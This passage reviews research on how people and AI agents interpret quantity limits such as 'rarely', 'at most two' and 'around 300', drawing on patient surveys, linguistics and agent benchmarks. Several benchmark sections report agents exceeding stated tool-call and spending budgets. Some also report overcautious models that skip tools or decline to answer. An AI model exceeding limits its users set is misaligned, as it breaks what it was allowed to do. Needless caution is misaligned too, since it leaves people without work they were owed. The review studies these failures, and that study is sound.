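A published definition could spare people most of these questions. In its 2009 guideline on product information for medicines, the European Commission assigns a frequency range to each of five words that describe how often side effects occur. It also tells companies to avoid loose statements such as "adverse reactions are normally rare". A company that follows the guideline knows which frequencies "rare" covers, and software could apply the same definition.

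The people who read the words don't usually share the definition. In a 2010 experiment, *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients saw five frequencies and chose one of the official words for each:

| Official word | Official range | Frequency shown | Patients who chose the official word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 5 | 56% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 40 | 49% |
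| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 29% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 24% |
| Very rare | less than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 42% |

Guessing among five words would give 20%, so the result for "rare" is barely better than chance. The most popular word for 1 in 4,000 was "uncommon", which 34% chose.

The mismatch is larger when people translate the word into a number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18% on average, 180 times the top of the official range (0.1%). Those who saw the equivalent number instead estimated 2.1%, which was still above the range.

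*Words or numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis, also found that the official words lead people to overestimate side effects, and that words affect decisions about taking a drug more than numbers do. Individual readings also vary widely. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a 2021 review of 33 studies, reports that people placed "rare" anywhere from 0% to 80% and "common" anywhere from 10% to 100%, so some people use "rare" for higher frequencies than others mean by "common".

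This gap could make an agent apply a limit much more strictly than its user intended. If "step on lava only rarely" means 18% of steps, an agent that takes 200 steps may step on lava 36 times. Under the official definition, it must avoid lava entirely, since even one step in 200 is too frequent. The patients were judging the risk of harm from a drug, and worry may have raised their estimates, so one should not apply the 18% to robots. But the studies do show that publishing a definition of a word does not make people use it that way.

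A definition works better if the speaker sees it when choosing the word. A settings page could offer "rarely (at most once a week)" and "occasionally (at most once a day)", so that the speaker picks a number along with the word. The speaker would answer this multiple-choice question once, although an engineer would still have to decide which choices to offer. People seem to like having the number. In 10 of the 12 groups that the 2021 review covers, most preferred numbers, either alone or with words. The European guideline also includes a "not known" category for side effects whose frequency cannot be established from the data. A list of limits could similarly include "ask me each time" for people who do not have a number in mind.

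## How accurately models read and keep exact limits

A limit such as "at most twice" gives an exact number, but an agent can still misread it, lose count of its actions, or exceed the limit even after reading it and counting correctly.

Tests usually record only whether the agent stayed within the limit, so they don't distinguish between these failures. Tests that give the agent the bound, the running count or both are more informative because they leave fewer possible explanations when it goes over.

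### "At most two" and "fewer than three"

For whole numbers, "at most two" and "fewer than three" both allow zero, one or two. The phrases differ for amounts that need not be whole. Two and a half hours is less than three hours but breaks a limit of at most two.

In 2007 the linguists Bart Geurts and Rick Nouwen argued that the two phrases also differ in meaning. On their account, "fewer than three" only places the number below three, while "at most two" makes two claims, that two is possible and that more than two is not. With $N$ for the number and ◇ for "it is possible that", the meanings are

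$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fewer than three:}\quad & N < 3 \\
\text{at most two:}\quad & \Diamond(N = 2)\;\wedge\;\neg\Diamond(N > 2).
\end{aligned}$$

Someone who knows that a colleague made exactly one call can say the colleague made "fewer than three". Saying "at most two" would be odd, because it suggests there may have been two.

The limit "You may call at most two experts" permits two calls and forbids a third. An agent that interprets this as a budget of one call has misread the sentence, even though it will never exceed the limit. HazardWorld's measure of excess cost could not detect this mistake, and neither can any other test that records only violations.

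"Up to five" is a less strict limit than "at most five". People say "up to five, maybe more", but "at most five, maybe more" sounds contradictory. A speaker who allows up to five searches might tolerate a sixth, though five is still the safe budget.

"Only once" can require an action as well as limit it. "Contact the client only once" suggests that the agent should contact the client, so making no contact would be a mistake, while "at most once" allows no contact. A cost budget of 1 prevents a second contact in both cases but does not enforce the requirement to make the first.

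### "At most twice as many"

The instruction "search the web at most twice as many times as you contact experts" sets a limit that depends on the number of contacts, rather than a fixed budget of two. With $w$ searches and $e$ contacts, the limit is $w \le 2e$, so each contact permits two more searches. A constrained Markov decision process can express this by assigning a cost of 1 to each search and −2 to each contact, with a budget of zero. The agent then has a reason to contact experts it doesn't need, so that it can search more.

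Someone also has to decide when the ratio must hold. If it must hold throughout the task, the agent cannot search until it has contacted an expert. If it only has to hold at the end, the agent can search six times and then contact three experts.

Ratio limits are common in optimisation problems, where a person describes a decision in words and a solver needs equations. Ramamonjison, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models from Problem Descriptions*, wrote 1,101 such problems, which became the basis of a competition called NL4Opt. In one of their examples, a woman's savings "should not exceed 60% of her total investment". *Synthesizing mixed-integer linear programming models from natural language descriptions* (2023) gives the general form of these limits as

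$$x_i \le c \sum_j x_j,$$

where the sum on the right includes $x_i$ itself. It is easy to get this wrong. A model that compared the savings with 60% of the *other* investments would cap them at 37.5% of the total.

Ramamonjison and colleagues built a system that scored 63% on translating objectives and constraints in subjects it had not trained on. Another system in their comparison scored 88% on the kinds of problem it had trained on but 45% on new ones.

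Language models can still reverse a limit when they turn it into equations and code. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that requires $5B \ge 2A$, for which a model wrote $5B \le 2A$ in both. Because the equations and code agree, only comparing them with the original text reveals the mistake. On six sets of optimisation problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 44.8% correctly without worked examples. The paper's repair system, which makes that comparison, raised the figure to 64.9%.

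The six sets do not include NL4Opt, and the scores are for whole problems. A problem with several constraints fails if any one of them is wrong, so the error rate on ratio limits alone could be much lower. But the scoring checks only the solver's final answer, so it misses a reversed limit that doesn't change the best solution.

The answer keys contain mistakes too. *Step-Opt* (2025) corrects the answer to an NL4Opt problem about a man who eats only bowls of salmon and bowls of eggs. He must get enough calories and protein with as little sodium as possible, and eggs can make up at most 40% of his meals. The original answer, 430.8 mg, requires fractional bowls, about 4.6 of salmon and 3.1 of eggs. With whole bowls, the minimum is 460 mg, from five of salmon and three of eggs, so the original key would have marked a correct answer wrong.

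### Older problems with numbers

Early language models had trouble with numbers. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the correct answer was a number that appears often in text.

Phrases such as "more than three" also caused errors. *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. One model was told that more than three people were injured in a crash and wrongly concluded that four were involved. RoBERTa, a widely used model at the time, was right on 68% of the 85 items whose conclusion contained "more than" and a number, compared with 87% of all items. However, nearly half of the 85 came from a test that people had written to fool models. On the other 45, RoBERTa got 40 right, close to its overall score.

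Strong current models are unlikely to break a small budget because of arithmetic errors. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to multiply between two and seven numbers of up to four digits each. Without a calculator, GPT-5.5 was right 99% of the time and a small Llama model 17%. But each multiplication fits in one prompt, so the test does not show whether a model can keep track of how many web searches it has already made an hour into a task.

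### Seven kinds of limit at once

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of stated limits on tool use. In each of its 200 tasks, a model must answer questions using about nine tools while following an average of seven kinds of rule. Some rules limit resources, such as rounds, total tool calls or calls to a particular tool. Others concern the order of calls, the arguments a tool accepts, or the length, format and content of the final answer.

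Ye and colleagues first had a language model solve each task, then added limits that its solution met, so that each task could be solved within its rules. They deliberately kept the model's false starts in the solution, so the limits should leave some room for error. However, this model could see the tools' code, which the tested models could not. Students then checked each task and its rules until two in a row found nothing to correct.

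After every step, a program checks whether the model has broken a rule. If it has, the program explains the violation and lets the model continue. It ignores calls beyond the total limit, and when a model uses up its calls to one tool, that tool becomes unavailable. The researchers tested nine models three times each. With extended reasoning switched on, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved with no violation | Tasks solved, including those with corrected violations |
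|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus was better at recovering. It corrected 65% of its violations after feedback, while o3 corrected only 19%. Whether avoiding violations or correcting them matters more depends on the limit. In this benchmark, a model can recover from an extra call because the program never runs it. If the limit were on emails to clients and nothing blocked an extra one, the model could not take it back.

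The low scores partly reflect how hard the tasks are, because a task counts only if the model also answers every question in it. The violation rates are more direct evidence about limits. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. But these rates overstate how often models break any single rule. A model that kept each of seven rules 90% of the time, independently, would break at least one in 52% of tasks. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3.2's 87% corresponds to keeping each rule about 75% of the time.

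Models most often broke the resource limits and the rules for the final answer. Among the resource limits, they broke those on tool calls most often.

None of this shows that the models misread the limits. A model can know that it has eight calls, waste seven on searches that find nothing, and then make two more because it still has no answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that models break limits because training rewards them for eventually succeeding by trial and error. In their tests, extended reasoning led GPT-5.1 to break fewer limits on particular tools but more limits on the total number of calls. Misreading doesn't explain this well, because both kinds of limit are plain numbers in the prompt and it is hard to see why reasoning would help the model read only one of them. Ye and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped the model plan its use of particular tools but also led it to explore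 more.

The test could also require the model to output, after each step, the limit and the number of calls it has made. If the model went over the limit, these outputs would show whether it had misread the limit, miscounted its calls, or got both right and made too many calls anyway.

The best models of late 2026 are also well ahead of these nine and would probably score higher. Tests of somewhat newer models, such as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, use different tasks, so their results do not show how much CCTU scores have improved.

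### Telling the agent what is left

Wu, Lee and colleagues tested whether models keep a budget better when the prompt states how many calls remain. A model went through 500 questions one at a time and decided for each whether to search the web. It had $10,000 for the whole set, and every search had the same price. Both versions of the prompt gave the budget, the price, the number of questions answered and the number of searches made so far. One version also stated how many searches were left. With the other version, the model had to work this out:

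$$\text{searches left} = \left\lfloor \frac{10{,}000}{\text{price}} \right\rfloor - \text{searches made}.$$

At $50 a search, for example, a model that has made 180 searches has 20 left.

When the prompt stated the remaining budget, most of the six open models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. One version of Qwen3-30B came closest to staying within budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 and another version of Qwen3-30B often went over even when a search cost more than $50. When the models had to calculate the remaining budget themselves, all of them failed to control their searching.

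Both prompts supply the count, so they differ only by a division and a subtraction. GPT-OSS-120B got 90% of the multiplications right without a calculator, so it could probably have worked out the remainder. Models seem not to do this arithmetic reliably unless something prompts them to. Similarly, the agents in Yang and colleagues' grid game hardly used the true budget until the system subtracted the steps already taken.

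The overruns are more surprising when the model was told how much budget remained, because it didn't have to count its searches or plan ahead. It only had to stop searching when none were left. But neither prompt included an instruction to stop when the money ran out. The rules only limited tool use to cases where outside information was necessary, so a model could have treated the budget as background information. An instruction such as "never exceed the budget" might have prevented some of the overruns. The open models are also fairly small, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters.

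Stronger models go over budget as well. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a strict budget for priced tools and reported the cost after every call. Strong models often exceeded the budget because they kept retrying failed calls or exploring without making progress. More advanced reasoning models stayed within the budget more often, but they were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than it allowed.

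An agent can read a limit correctly and still exceed it by underestimating retries. If a call works with probability $\rho$ and the agent repeats it until it succeeds, it needs $1/\rho$ attempts on average. A $2 call that works one time in four therefore costs $8 on average, so an agent that plans for $2 will run over budget. To prevent this, the researchers built a planner that simulates the rest of the agent's plan, divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success, and rejects a call if the total exceeds the agent's remaining budget.

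### Keeping a budget without using it

An agent can also stay within a budget by accident. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks with priced tools and an explicit budget. A search of local documents cost 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. On 72 of the tasks, a cheap search was enough to find the answer. One of these had a budget of 90 units, which one web search and one document read would exceed. Claude Sonnet went over budget on 74% of these 72 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99%.

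GPT-5.4 spent much less, but this may not reflect better budgeting. It answered only 25% of the cheap tasks correctly, often guessing from prior knowledge. On tasks that required deep research, it never used the deep-research tool, and in 45 of 115 cases it declined to answer for lack of evidence.

To test whether GPT-5.4 responded to the budget at all, the researchers gave it three different ones. The smallest could not cover deep research, the expensive option, but the other two could. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 used deep research rose from 0% to only 3%. It mostly spent little by default, and a model that does so will stay within nearly any budget, whether or not it takes the limit into account.

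A test has to vary the number in a limit to detect whether an agent is ignoring it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the agent without a separate interpreter took about four steps on forbidden squares whether its limit was zero, two or four. If the test had used only a limit of four, the agent would have seemed to keep to it almost perfectly.

### Dividing one budget among several tasks

An agent that reads, counts and obeys a limit perfectly can still use its allowance badly. A research assistant allowed five expert contacts for the week might use all five on Monday's first question. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *R³-Bench* by giving models six problems at once with one shared budget.

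Each set of six problems contained three easy, two medium and one hard, in random order. The researchers built 50 sets each for mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. They measured how much each model used without a limit, then set its budget to 20% or 80% of that amount. In one version, models worked without tools under a limit on the text they could produce. In the other, they used tools under a limit on the number of actions, and the software showed them how many they had used and how many were left.

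The software enforced both limits, so no model could go over. With tools, models did not have to read the limit or keep count, so the results reflect only how well they used it. Without tools, a model was given its limit but no running count of the text it had written, so it also had to estimate how much was left.

Wang, Ma and colleagues compared each score with the score that the best division of the same budget would have given, based on how often the model had solved each problem on its own. A better division existed in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version. Without tools, models solved on average 1.16 fewer problems out of six than they would have with the best division. The gap varied widely. With tools and the looser budget, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 5.12 abstract-reasoning problems, compared with 5.34 under the best division. Without tools and with the tighter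 budget, GPT-5.5 solved 0.34 of them, compared with 1.94 under the best division.

The best division uses success rates that the model could not have known in advance, so no real agent could close the whole gap. Splitting the budget equally is a fairer comparison, and under the looser budget without tools it would have beaten at least three of the six models. This comparison still favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several earlier attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

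The order of the problems provides evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. The models used their budgets on problems in the order they came. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first under both budgets, even though the order was random and the last problem was therefore no harder on average. Under the tighter budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the text that the researchers could assign to a problem, compared with an equal share of 17%.

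The researchers required three of the models to try every problem once before spending more on any of them. With tools and the tighter budget, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, and the other two models also improved at programming. But the rule lowered those two models' mathematics scores. The researchers suggest that a quick attempt at a programming problem produces useful feedback, such as a failed test, while a quick attempt at a mathematics problem often gives little indication of whether more work would help.

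### Training agents to keep a budget

If models go over budget because training taught them to keep trying until they succeed, different training should help. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* tests this on two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models completed everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps, and played a text version of a grid game. The prompt for each task stated a budget of steps, app calls or units of text, and the software reported how much was left after every turn. Because the agents never had to count, the experiment tests how well they act within a known limit.

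Before this training, the 9-billion model completed 37% of the app tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded only success improved these results, but the agents still often went over. The researchers then compared ten rewards that took the budget into account. For each budget they found the reward that led to the most tasks completed in time, and measured how far the others fell short of it:

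| What happens when a training run goes over budget | Average shortfall from the best reward |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a learned penalty for going over, plus more for going further over | 2.9 points |
| The agent gets nothing, even if it succeeds | 3.3 points |
| The agent gets −1, even if it succeeds | 6.0 points |
| The software stops the run at the budget | 7.6 points |
| The agent pays only in proportion to the overrun | 14.0 points |

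The learned penalty is a Lagrange multiplier with a separate value for each budget. Each value rises when more than 5% of the runs with that budget go over budget. If training limited only the overall rate of overruns, an agent could keep exceeding tight budgets and compensate by staying within generous ones.

Stopping a run at the budget worked less well than letting it go over and giving it no reward. If every run stops at the limit, training has no overruns to penalise. The reward of −1 generally produced the fewest overruns, but the agents completed fewer tasks in time. The researchers suggest that this reward made the agents hesitate near the limit, where giving up is the safest choice.

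Most of these comparisons use one training run per reward. Repeated runs with the proportional penalty differed by about ten points at some budgets, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 points means little. However, the proportional penalty also did worse than a competing reward when the researchers repeated training with both.

Unlike GPT-5.4 in *EcoAgent-Bench*, the trained agents adjusted to the number in the prompt, including budgets they had not seen in training. Three of them made about 1.9 app calls per step when given ten steps and about 1.5 when given 32. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step whatever its budget.

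Packing more calls into each step is a sensible way to save steps, and the prompt recommended it. But it makes the effect of a limit depend heavily on what counts as one event. At 1.9 calls per step, an agent with ten steps can make 19 calls. If the speaker had said "ten steps" to limit the load on the apps, the agent would have kept the limit exactly and nearly doubled the load. In the grid game, an agent with a budget of seven turns sent seven moves in a single turn.

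None of the rewards produced an agent that always stayed within its budget, so a limit that an agent must never exceed still needs an external counter. Training can make the counter less disruptive, because an agent that plans around its budget is more likely to finish before the counter blocks it.

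## Whether vague quantity words have stable numbers

A trained interpreter can learn a number for "rarely" only if people mean roughly the same thing by it. Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on frequency words since the 1940s. People mostly agree on how to rank the words from least to most frequent, and group averages are fairly steady, but individuals often mean quite different numbers by the same word.

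### From "rarely" to a number of steps

Eighty-five students at Chemnitz University of Technology rated 11 German frequency words while thinking about their coursework. For each word, they wrote down how many work tasks out of 100 it typically described, and the fewest and most it could describe. The closest word to "rarely" on their list translates as "infrequently". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives human figures for "rare" and "seldom" in a table that combines several older surveys.

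| Word | Who rated it | Average share | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare | people in older surveys | 7% | 70 |
| seldom | people in older surveys | 16% | 160 |
| infrequently | German students | 19% | 185 |
| sometimes | German students | 33% | 331 |
| often | German students | 70% | 697 |

For a task of 1,000 steps, these averages put "rarely" between 70 and 185 steps. Individual answers vary far more. The readings of "rare" in the 2021 review of health studies would range from 0 to 800 steps, while the European definition for side effects would allow at most one.

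Few managers who told an assistant to contact outside experts "only rarely" would be happy with even 70 emails. The researchers told the students to think of 100 work tasks and asked only for a share, but a limit on an agent usually leaves the total open. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps but only 20 moments at which an expert could help. Then 7% of the steps is 70 contacts, while 7% of the moments is one or two. The choice of total changes the budget by a factor of 50, whereas switching from the figure for "rare" to the one for "infrequently" changes it by a factor of less than three.

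The students also disagreed with each other. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 11 percentage points for "sometimes" and 13 for "often". If the answers follow a bell curve, an agent that took "sometimes" to mean 33% would exceed what half of the students typically meant. To stay within what nine in ten students typically meant, it would have to use 19%, the students' average for "infrequently". An agent that tries to be safe for nearly everyone therefore loses much of the difference between "sometimes" and "infrequently".

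Basing a limit on the highest frequency a word covers, rather than the typical one, would raise all of these budgets. People would still disagree about the number, because they also differ about where a word stops applying.

### Order is steadier than value

The researchers in Chemnitz drew a curve for each word, showing how well it fitted every frequency from 0 to 100, and measured how much the curves overlapped. "Frequently" and "often" shared about 81% of their area, and "occasionally" and "sometimes" about 75%. They counted two words as clearly different if they shared no more than 30%. "Infrequently" and "sometimes" met this threshold, as did "sometimes" and "often". A settings page offering only those three words would therefore give users choices they could tell apart, even though they might disagree about the number behind each one.

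Pezzelle, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2018), in *Some of Them Can be Guessed!*, provide less direct evidence about order. They removed a quantity word such as "few", "some" or "most" from each of 506 passages and asked people to pick the missing word from nine. People agreed on the right word in only 26% of passages, but when they were wrong they usually chose a word for a similar amount, such as "some" in place of "a few". The exception was "none", which people replaced with "all" in 12 of the 36 passages where it was the right word and they settled on an answer. Readers can evidently tell that a sentence is about an extreme without knowing which one.

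Averages are also fairly stable. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected figures for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, and some of the work they reviewed found little change over 20 years. "Always" averaged 98% and "never" 1%. Mosteller and Youtz thought most of the expressions were steady enough to be given standard meanings.

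They also found a simple rule for words such as "very", which roughly halve the distance to the nearest end of the scale:

$$p_{\text{very}} \approx \begin{cases} p/2 & \text{for a low word,} \\ 100 - (100 - p)/2 & \text{for a high word.} \end{cases}$$

The table from Duan and colleagues fits this rule well. It has "likely" at 65.5%, so the rule predicts 82.8% for "very likely", and the table has 85.3%. For "very unlikely", the rule predicts 9.9% and the table has 11.6%. The two collections may draw on some of the same surveys, so this is not an independent test. If the rule also holds for limits, "very rarely" allows about half as much as "rarely", and a system could apply that ratio without knowing exactly what the speaker meant by "rarely".

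Individuals can disagree widely about what a phrase means even when its median is similar across groups. *Words or numbers?*, a 1989 survey with the same main title as the 2014 meta-analysis on side effects, asked 56 general practitioners to put percentages on 23 phrases they might use about the chance of a headache from a medicine. The doctors' answers varied widely, yet the medians for several phrases were close to those from other groups of medical professionals, and some were identical. A stable median is useful to a company that writes for thousands of readers, but an agent usually takes its limits from one person, whose number could be far from the median.

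### What people expect changes the number

If a vague word's cut-off moves with expectations, as the threshold account holds, no fixed number will fit "few" or "many" in every situation. Experiments with pictures partly support this account. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) used 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects. Its 203 participants each used a slider to rate the accuracy of 100 statements such as "There are a lot of apples in the image."

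Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, while ratings for "few" and "a few" fell. The kind of object also affected the ratings, though less than the number did. People accepted "many" more readily for things that are large in real life, so 20 horses would be more likely to count as "many" than 20 beads. Half of the variation in the ratings remained unexplained even after accounting for the number of objects, their usual size, the share of the picture they filled, and consistent differences between people and between types of object.

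Wong and colleagues give an example of what might explain some of the rest. Nobody would say there were many people at a conference after seeing 20, but 20 toddlers there might well be "many". They also cite earlier findings that the size of the whole set affects how people interpret a quantity word, for instance when they say how many marbles out of 12 are "several".

An agent that searches the web hundreds of times a day may email a client once a week, so "rarely" probably allows more searches than emails. In Yang and colleagues' system, the network that predicts the budget processes the whole sentence, including the event, so it could in principle learn a different number for each event. But it would need examples of "rarely" for many kinds of event, and the right number would change if the agent moved to a job where emailing clients was routine.

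### Ten words and one small model

Daniel Tabach's experiment in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* is closer to an agent's situation because the model had to act on the vague word. Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to change how architects divided their time among three tasks. The model did this by calling a tool with a number. Tabach varied only the intensity word, the starting share of time and the temperature.

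In one part of the experiment, the request was "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", with one of ten words in the gap. Tabach ran each word 30 times. At a temperature of zero, the ten words produced only five different medians:

| Word | Median share of time the model chose |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | between 60% and 70% |
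| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The model kept the rough order but treated the four weakest words identically and gave "moderately" a lower number than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have taken "moderately" as advice to keep things moderate.

However, the 50% is hard to interpret. The request did not include the share of time architects currently spent on innovation, so the model had no baseline for "slightly more". Tabach also did not test a request without an intensity word. The model might have answered 50% to any request for more innovation.

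In the other part, the request stated the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Tabach used a rank-based measure to compare how much of the variation in the model's answers was associated with the current share and how much with the word. The figures were 0.78 for the current share and 0.08 for the word.

This ratio doesn't by itself show that the words had no stable meaning, because a model with stable meanings could produce it too. The answers are final shares, not changes, so they depend on the starting share whatever the word means. Suppose a model always added 5 percentage points for half of the words and 20 for the other half. Over Tabach's nine starting shares from 0% to 75%, the starting share would account for ten times as much of the ordinary variance in the final shares as the word would.

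The sizes of the changes are better evidence. When innovation started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to final shares about 40 points higher than the weaker words did. The gap was 5 points at a starting share of 50% and zero at 75%, where the median for every word was 80%. The model could have raised the share from 75% by as much as 25 points, so the upper limit does not explain why "drastically" added no more than "slightly". For starting shares of 25% or less, the word explained 65% of the variation and the starting share explained 13%. For starting shares from 32% to 75%, the word explained only 6.5%. Tabach chose where to divide the range after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are weaker evidence than the pattern.

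At 89%, the model sometimes made no change. The five weakest words, including "moderately", always led to a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to a change, and "dramatically" did so only once in 30 runs. When the model made no change, it usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. But "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30 runs, with a median of 91.2%. Most people would consider "dramatically" and "drastically" the same request, yet a user who replaced the first with the second would usually have got an increase instead of no change.

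Tabach repeated everything at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 6,620 runs. The answers varied more, but the number of different medians rose only from five to six. Each of the two rounds also included ten requests for an exact share, and the model set every one correctly. The software could therefore pass numbers through correctly, and the odd results came from how the model turned words into numbers.

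The experiment's main gap is the lack of a human comparison. People might also treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same, or make smaller changes when a share is already high, and Tabach plans a survey to test this. Tabach also chose the order of the ten words, basing it only partly on a standard grammar of English. The results cover only increases, in one made-up task with one small model. They may not apply to limits, because "slightly increase" describes a change, while "only rarely" sets a maximum.

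### Words for probability

Several studies have compared how models and people interpret words such as "unlikely". These studies are only indirect evidence here, because such words describe how probable an event is rather than how often an agent may do something. But both tasks require a model to turn a word into a number.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open models, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. They used the averages from Mosteller and Youtz as the human baseline. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and almost exactly matched the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

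The models gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the expressions in between. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. People also disagree about this word more than about most others, with some taking it to mean close to zero and others close to 50. The gap may be larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the difference was only about two points, and Petridis and colleagues do not consider it established. The human figures are decades old, so changes in how people use the words could explain part of the gap.

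In another test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Tabach tested, was off by 15. Four of the smaller models did worse than always answering 50. Larger models may therefore have steadier numbers for intensity words than Tabach found, though nobody has run Tabach's experiment on them.

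Duan and colleagues report much bigger differences between people and models, but they measured something else. They had GPT-4o answer science questions using phrases such as "very likely", then calculated which number for each phrase would best predict whether the answer was correct. "Very likely" came out at 36%, compared with 85% for people, and "likely" at 0%, compared with 66%. The figures are low because GPT-4o was often wrong when it used the phrases, so they are not evidence that it would take a user's "likely" to mean 0%. The results from Petridis and colleagues suggest that models don't interpret the word that way.

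### Choosing a word and judging it

A model can also use a vague word differently when producing it than when judging it. Wong and colleagues tested five fairly small models that process images and text. They first measured the probability each model assigned to statements such as "There are many horses in the image" as descriptions of a photograph. In separate tests, they asked the models to rate the statements from 0 to 100 and to pick the most accurate one from a list.

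The results depended on how the models were tested. For the model Molmo, the probability of "a lot of" tended to be lower for photographs where people found the phrase more accurate, with a correlation of −0.21. When Molmo picked from a list, the correlation was +0.35. Three of the models gave usable ratings from 0 to 100, but most of their ratings were close to one end of the scale, as if a quantity was either "many" or not. The two most consistent models, both from the LLaVA family, accepted "some" for almost any number of objects, probably because they interpreted it as "at least one". If a model interpreted "you may send some emails" this way, the instruction would set no upper limit.

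These models are well behind current ones. But the finding matters for any system that uses the same model both to choose a budget from the word "rarely" and to judge afterwards whether the agent acted rarely. The budget and the later judgment could disagree, and the system would then penalize the agent for using the budget it was given.

### "Around 300"

"Around 300" gives a number but leaves unclear how far from it the speaker would accept, or whether a lower figure is as bad as a higher one. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this phrase when shopping. Each of its 291 tasks asks for several items that belong together, such as a phone and its accessories or a meal for a group, and comes with five or six coupons. The request gives the budget in yuan as a cap, an explicit range or "around" some amount. The budget applies to the final price, after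 coupons and including delivery.

To decide what "around" should allow, the researchers showed 35 people shopping requests with target amounts and asked for the lowest and highest final prices that would still be "about" the target. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above. The benchmark allows 15% in both directions, with a minimum of 5 yuan, and rounds the ends of the band outwards. For a basket that costs 298.14 yuan, the request says "around 300" and the band runs from 250 to 350. Partly because of the rounding, the upper limit is higher than the 339 yuan that the survey's 13% would allow. On a 10-yuan order, the 5-yuan minimum makes the band 5 to 15.

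The researchers ran 11 agents, each with and without extended reasoning. Across these 22 configurations, the final prices compared with the budgets as follows:

| Wording of the budget | Baskets within the budget |
|---|---|
| "should not exceed" an amount | 85% |
| "between" two amounts | 87% |
| "around" an amount | 49% |

When requests said "around", 36% of the baskets were too cheap. The agents could keep within a band, since they did so 87% of the time when the request stated both ends. The "around" tasks were probably no harder, because the wording of each budget was effectively random. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents often took "around" to mean "at most". This fits the results well, since counting the cheap baskets as acceptable raises compliance from 49% to 85%, exactly the rate for stated caps.

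Whether the cheap baskets are mistakes depends on what the shopper meant by the number. Li and colleagues argue that "around 300" indicates a level of spending, and that a much cheaper basket may mean lower quality, smaller quantities or missing items. This is convincing for a gift, where the amount spent is part of the purpose. But the benchmark checks separately whether a basket contains what the shopper asked for. A basket that costs 240 yuan can therefore meet every stated requirement and still fail, even though many shoppers would be happy with it.

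The survey cannot show whether underspending is an error, because the researchers asked people what counts as "about" 300. Someone can say that 240 is not about 300 and still be happy to pay 240. To find out, the researchers would have to show people a complete basket for 240 and ask whether they would rather have one for 300.

For limits on an agent's actions, it helps to ask whether the speaker would be pleased, other things being equal, if the number turned out lower. Someone who allows "around 300" steps on lava would presumably prefer 100, so the phrase works as a cap. Someone who asks an agent to survey "around ten experts" needs roughly ten answers, and three would be a failure. A standard cost budget covers the first case but not the second, which needs a lower bound as well:

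$$L \le \sum_t c_t \le U .$$

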